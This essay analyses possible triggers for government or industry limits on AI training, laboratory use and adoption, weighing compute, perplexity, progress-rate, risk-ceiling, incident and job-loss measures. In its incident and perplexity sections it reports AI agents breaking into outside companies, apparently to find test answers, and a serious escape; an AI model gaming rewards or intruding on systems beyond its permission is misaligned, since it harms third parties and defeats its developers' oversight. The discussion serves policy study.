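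Lifting a limit when its trigger disappears can be a mistake, because the limit itself may have made the trigger disappear. Suppose a law caps research compute when AI progress reaches twice its normal rate, and ends the cap when progress returns to normal. The cap slows progress, so it is lifted, and progress speeds up again although nobody has made AI any safer. It would be better to end the cap when safeguards have improved, for example when a new way of monitoring AI agents passes a test specified in the law. A limit on adoption could end when most of the people who lost their jobs have found new ones. An expiry date would also help, since the legislature would have to decide whether to renew the limit if safeguards hadn't improved.

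### How early a trigger has to come

A trigger comes early enough if

time from trigger to harm ≥ time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce

In Gan's main scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from an Automated Coder to an AI that outperforms top human experts, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Suppose the Automated Coder triggers a limit on training and laboratory use, but auditors take three months to confirm it has arrived, Congress takes a year to pass a law, and the regulator takes three months to start enforcing it. The limit would then begin after 18 months, just as the dangerous period ends. If Congress had already passed the law and an agency needed only a month to apply it, that month would replace the year in Congress, and the limit would begin after seven months.

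Those times aren't especially pessimistic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast its models were improving. Under California's SB 27, independent checks would start 18 months after the compute cap.

The unemployment rate is a slow indicator. Suppose a country with a labor force of 170 million can find new work for 125,000 displaced people a month, and job losses from AI double every six months. Unemployment doesn't rise until losses reach 125,000 a month, and it then takes about a year to rise by one percentage point. If the government acts at that point and needs six months to set and enforce a limit on adoption, monthly losses double again before the limit starts.

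| | Jobs lost to AI per month | Displaced people waiting for work |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reach what the economy can absorb | 125,000 | None |
| A year later, unemployment is up one point | 500,000 | 1.7 million |
| Six months after that, the limit starts | 1,000,000 | 5.3 million |

The delay is even longer if some of those people stop looking for work, because they are no longer counted as unemployed. A government that acted when losses reached 62,500 a month would have its limit ready just as they reached 125,000, before any queue had formed. But if losses leveled off at 80,000 instead, the limit would slow adoption unnecessarily.

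### What a false alarm costs

An earlier trigger usually means more false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AI is about to cause $1 trillion of damage, and a six-month limit would prevent half of it. The limit costs $50 billion, which is half of the first year's benefits in the break-even example. The trigger goes off in 90% of dangerous years and 10% of safe ones.

About two thirds of the alarms are false, because most years are safe. The trigger is still worth having, since on average it saves $22.5 billion a year and costs $7 billion. If the possible damage were less than about $310 billion, the trigger would cost more than it saved.

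False alarms also wear out public patience. After two unnecessary slowdowns, a legislature might repeal the law before the year it was needed. To reduce false alarms, a government could require two signs before starting a limit and send in auditors when only one appears. If the signs were independent, both would appear in 1% of safe years and 81% of dangerous ones. But two signs taken from the same tests of the same models would often be wrong together.

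### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project is confident that companies should slow down sharply around the Automated Coder milestone, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for reaching that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

No company is likely to face that choice, so auditors would have to estimate what a company would do. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide, since engineers may still decide what to build and correct the result. A better guide might be the share of code changes that still need a human to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind put this at about 88% in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A company could easily inflate this figure, though, by having an engineer approve every change.

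The AI Futures Project itself warns that by the time people agree the Automated Coder has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. The Automated Coder's arrival is probably an early enough trigger for a limit, but only if somebody has settled in advance what evidence will count as proof of it.

### A doubled rate of progress

Anthropic sets its own threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version that took effect in July. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

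Because the company only has to *expect* a doubling, the threshold could give some warning. But whether a company meets it depends heavily on how the company measures progress. METR compared growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 until then. According to Bot Mutiny, the index has been growing 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that wanted to avoid a limit could choose a method that kept the figure below two.

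The cause is even harder to establish. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, which meets the threshold only on a loose reading. AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

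A legal version of this threshold would need an outside auditor and a method fixed beforehand. The threshold is still one of the better candidates because it responds to the speed of AI improvement, which makes a slowdown urgent. If models improve twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

### Training compute

Laws already use compute thresholds, though mostly to decide which companies have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

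Compute is the easiest of these triggers to measure, and a company knows how much a training run will use before starting it. A data center with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, takes 29 days to reach 10²⁶ calculations. An inspector who knew about the chips could anticipate a training run of that size.

However, the threshold doesn't correspond to any fixed level of danger. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training had probably passed 10²⁵ calculations in 2023, when Amodei thought slowing down made little sense. A limit tied to that number would have started then and never ended. Compute thresholds are more useful for deciding which companies a limit covers than for deciding when it should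 start.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of its training.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The log-perplexity is the average loss over a long text, and lower values mean better predictions. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%.

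OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The probabilities follow from these scores if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
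| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to train past a limit until people have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

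Pachocki's plan would limit training, and it does well on the test that most other triggers fail, because better safeguards would end the limit. The limit would also take effect early, since developers can measure perplexity before they teach a model to act as an agent. But Pachocki has not set a number or a milestone, and no government has backed the plan. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is unfair to the idea, but it is reasonable until someone sets specific numbers.

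### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, because it is easy to game and doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which such a limit would push companies to use more.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The difference comes from training after the stage that perplexity measures. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A trigger based on perplexity would have registered very little change in those years, when AI went from answering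 questions to doing long programming jobs.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tries to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has risen 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If frontier companies followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take about two years under a cap. Ivanov isn't sure they would, because a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would presumably put far more effort into everything else, so progress might slow by less than half.

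Kaplan warns that this shift could be dangerous in itself. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, and a model can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't intend. In one extreme case, agents broke into another company, apparently to find the answers to a test.

Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A model that divides the file into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, while one that divides it into 1,250 has an average of 0.72 and seems much closer to a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per character would correct this. Companies would also have to use the same test, whereas each now uses its own private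 code. An outside auditor could keep a secret text for this purpose.

The objection I would find hardest to answer comes from a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. If he is right, nobody knows whether a limit at 0.70 would come too late or needlessly early.

### A monthly ceiling on risk

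The AI Futures Project's ceiling of about 1% a month is both a trigger and a limit. It would restrict training and laboratory use only while the danger lasted, so it needs no separate rule for when the restrictions end.

The main difficulty in basing a limit on risk is measuring the risk. Assessors would first have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project contrasts late signs of catastrophe, such as more than a billion deaths, with early ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's own data center. It prefers the early signs because the government might be powerless by the time the late ones appear, but it admits that the early ones are vaguer and harder to agree on.

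The ceiling would apply to a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, so one pessimist could decide the outcome. If three assessors with equal weight put the monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is 1.2% and the company has to slow down, although two of the three think the risk is well below the ceiling. Using the middle estimate would avoid that, but it would ignore the third assessor even if she had found something the others had missed. METR's existing report on frontier risk gives no numerical estimates, so nobody yet knows how far apart assessors' estimates would be.

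### Incidents

Incidents are a more concrete trigger. For example, a law could tighten the limit on laboratory use whenever an AI system broke into outside computers without its developer's permission. The tighter limit would come too late to prevent that incident, but it could take effect well before a worse one.

Serious incidents are rare, which makes a trend hard to see. If they average two a year, chance alone will produce four or more in 14% of years. If AI becomes twice as dangerous and the average rises to four, a limit triggered by four incidents in a year will fail to take effect in 43% of years. A single severe incident may be a better trigger than a yearly count.

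A company that expects a slowdown after every incident also has a reason to hide incidents. Large penalties for concealment would help. Reports from victims would too, since Hugging Face detected its intruders before OpenAI connected them to a test. The limit could end when investigators had found the cause and checked that the company had fixed it.

### Job losses

No government seems to have written a job-loss trigger for AI into law. The natural measure is the number of people losing work to AI divided by the number of displaced people finding new work. If this ratio stays above one for several months, the number of displaced people without new work is growing, and a government could slow AI adoption or start taxing it.

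Official statistics aren't designed for this. The US government asks people who lost long-held jobs whether they have found new ones, but only every two years. Unemployment insurance claims come out weekly, but they leave out graduates who have never had a job, and the effects of AI seem to be appearing in slower hiring. Employers could also game the measure by describing layoffs as ordinary restructuring. A government that wants to use this trigger would have to start collecting better data years beforehand.

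### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Amodei's case for slowing down depends partly on his report that progress has sped up since the summer. The best outside evidence for that speedup is METR's assessment at Anthropic, which estimates that progress there is about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence covers well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than much of the work in a laboratory.

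In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

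Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

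Both statements can be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so AI could be contributing a lot even while the index stays steady. Things may also have changed between October and late November. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and companies can release models more often without improving them any faster.

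METR's figures also suggest that Anthropic may be unusual. When METR included models from all developers, progress was 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean that part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

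OpenAI's perplexity scores also improved steeply in 2026, although, according to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artifact of measurement. The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, and AI probably caused much of it. It is still unclear whether the whole industry has sped up as much.

It is also unclear how long the acceleration will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop it, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Extrapolating from one year's acceleration is risky, as he partly concedes, because bottlenecks often go unnoticed until somebody reaches them.

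### Which triggers have gone off

| Possible trigger | What it would slow | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Training and laboratory use | Apparently not reached |
| Progress twice as fast as before | Training and laboratory use | Probably reached at Anthropic, but not at Google DeepMind in October |
| 10²⁵ training calculations | Training | Passed years ago |
| Perplexity | Training | OpenAI has reached about 0.76, but developers have agreed on no limit |
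| Risk above 1% a month | Training and laboratory use | No agreed estimate |
| Serious incident | Laboratory use | OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July, but no law makes this a trigger |
| More people losing jobs to AI than finding new ones | Adoption | No sign of it across the US economy |

The employment data therefore give little reason to limit adoption now. The case for limiting laboratory use is much stronger, because both signs that have appeared, faster progress and a serious escape, concern work inside the companies.

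A limit that takes seven months to start has to be justified by the models that will exist by then, so METR's judgment that the July models carried little catastrophic risk isn't enough to decide whether to impose one. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, models will improve as much in those seven months as they once did in 14.

### Act now, at a milestone, or prepare first

Writing for the AI Futures Project in December, Lifland calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, so waiting for a clearer sign would waste time that is already too short.

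In August, some members of the same group had thought that slowing down sharply at once would clearly be good, while others had thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. Starting early sets a precedent and gives officials practice, and a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind. But slowing down early delays the Automated Coder more than it lengthens the period afterward, when extra time may matter most.

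Häggström also wants development to stop and ridicules Anthropic's 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once rapid self-improvement begins, so the waits would add 12 weeks in total.

Others would act at a milestone. Pachocki's limits and Amodei's capability thresholds are two versions of this. Amodei also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". That promise is a poor trigger because nobody outside the company can measure what its leaders believe, and they have strong commercial reasons to keep believing that safe AI is possible.

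A third position is that governments should build the power to act now and decide later whether to use it. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock make this case in *Radical Optionality*. They think AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, but that AI could transform society within about ten years, though nobody knows how or when. Because the institutions needed to govern AI well are slow to build, they argue, governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable will be too late to respond in proportion.

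Winter and Bullock would start with reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, secure ways for allied governments to share information, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They would also have governments build the capacity to test models before release and set voluntary standards for protecting model weights. None of these measures limits the rate of deployment. Winter and Bullock expect them to cost taxpayers some money and companies almost nothing.

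Their argument fits the timing calculation. In the Automated Coder example, having the law and the agency ready brought the limit forward by 11 months. Preparation also costs much less than a false alarm, so even people who doubt that a limit will ever be needed have reason to support it.

But Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate once the need is clear, and people may never agree that it is. An agency with broad powers and no trigger could also wait too long, or use them against a company the president dislikes. Congress could deal with both problems if the law creating the agency specified the trigger, how to measure it, and the conditions for ending the limit.

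The AI Futures Project's members agree that companies and the government should try moderate limits immediately. They suggest starting with a rule that companies devote 5% to 20% of their compute to safety research and publish the results. Such a trial would slow research only slightly and would show how long detection and enforcement take.
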